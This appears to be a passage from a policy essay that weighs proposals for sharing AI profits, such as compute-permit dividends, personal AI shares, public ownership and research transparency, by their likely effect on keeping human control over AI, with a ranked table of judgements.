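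The claim that voters would oppose safety rules for this reason is only a guess. Many people would give up $1,200 to avoid a serious risk of death, and some would not connect the rule to the payment unless AI companies advertised the link. Personal AI shares could have a stronger effect than a dividend from a public fund, because people would see the value of their own shares fall.

Sharing the gains could also weaken opposition to AI from people who expect to lose their jobs, as Liam Byrne hopes it will in Britain. That opposition may help prevent loss of control by slowing AI development. But people who are short of money may find it harder to accept a pause that eliminates jobs, such as those in data-centre construction. A basic income that continued during the pause would make it easier for them to support it.

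A dividend from compute permits could give voters a reason to support limits, because permits have value only if companies want to build more than the limit allows. Suppose a government sells 100 permits for $1 billion each, then cuts the number to 80. Revenue rises if the price goes above $1.25 billion and falls if it stays below. Voters would therefore gain from some restrictions but lose from very strict ones. If AI became much more profitable, voters might also press the government to sell more permits.

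### Which proposals help and which hurt

The table ranks the proposals from most to least helpful for keeping control. The order is a judgement based on the arguments above, since no study has compared them directly.

| Proposal | Likely effect on the chance of keeping control | How firm the judgement is |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety methods and information about risks | Raises it | Fairly firm |
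| Compute permits with a public dividend | Raises it if the cap holds | Moderate for the cap, weak for the dividend |
| Total research transparency under a working treaty | Probably raises it | Weak |
| Shares that rival developers hold in each other | Probably raises it slightly | Weak |
| UBI from general taxation | Little effect at first | Moderate while AI profits are a small part of income |
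| A windfall clause that pays charities | Little effect | Moderate |
| Public ownership of half of each company, with votes | Could raise or lower it | Very weak |
| A small government stake without a board seat | Probably lowers it slightly | Weak |
| Personal AI shares for every citizen | Probably lowers it slightly | Weak |
| Total research transparency without limits on development | Lowers it | Moderate |

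Publishing safety methods takes priority because it can help every developer avoid a disaster while revealing little to rivals about how to build stronger AI. But some safety methods also make models more useful, so publishing them may speed up AI progress a little.

Total research transparency appears twice because a treaty greatly changes its effect. Even with a treaty, the judgement is weak, because secret projects could use the published methods and the agreement might not last. The judgement without a treaty would change if outside researchers solved alignment problems much faster than competitors copied new capabilities.

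Of the proposals, public ownership of half of each company has the effect on loss of control that is hardest to predict. A careful commission could slow several rivals at once, which no private shareholder can do today. But if the commission were under pressure to pay larger dividends, it could push the same companies to release models sooner. The government would also share in the profits of the companies it is responsible for regulating.
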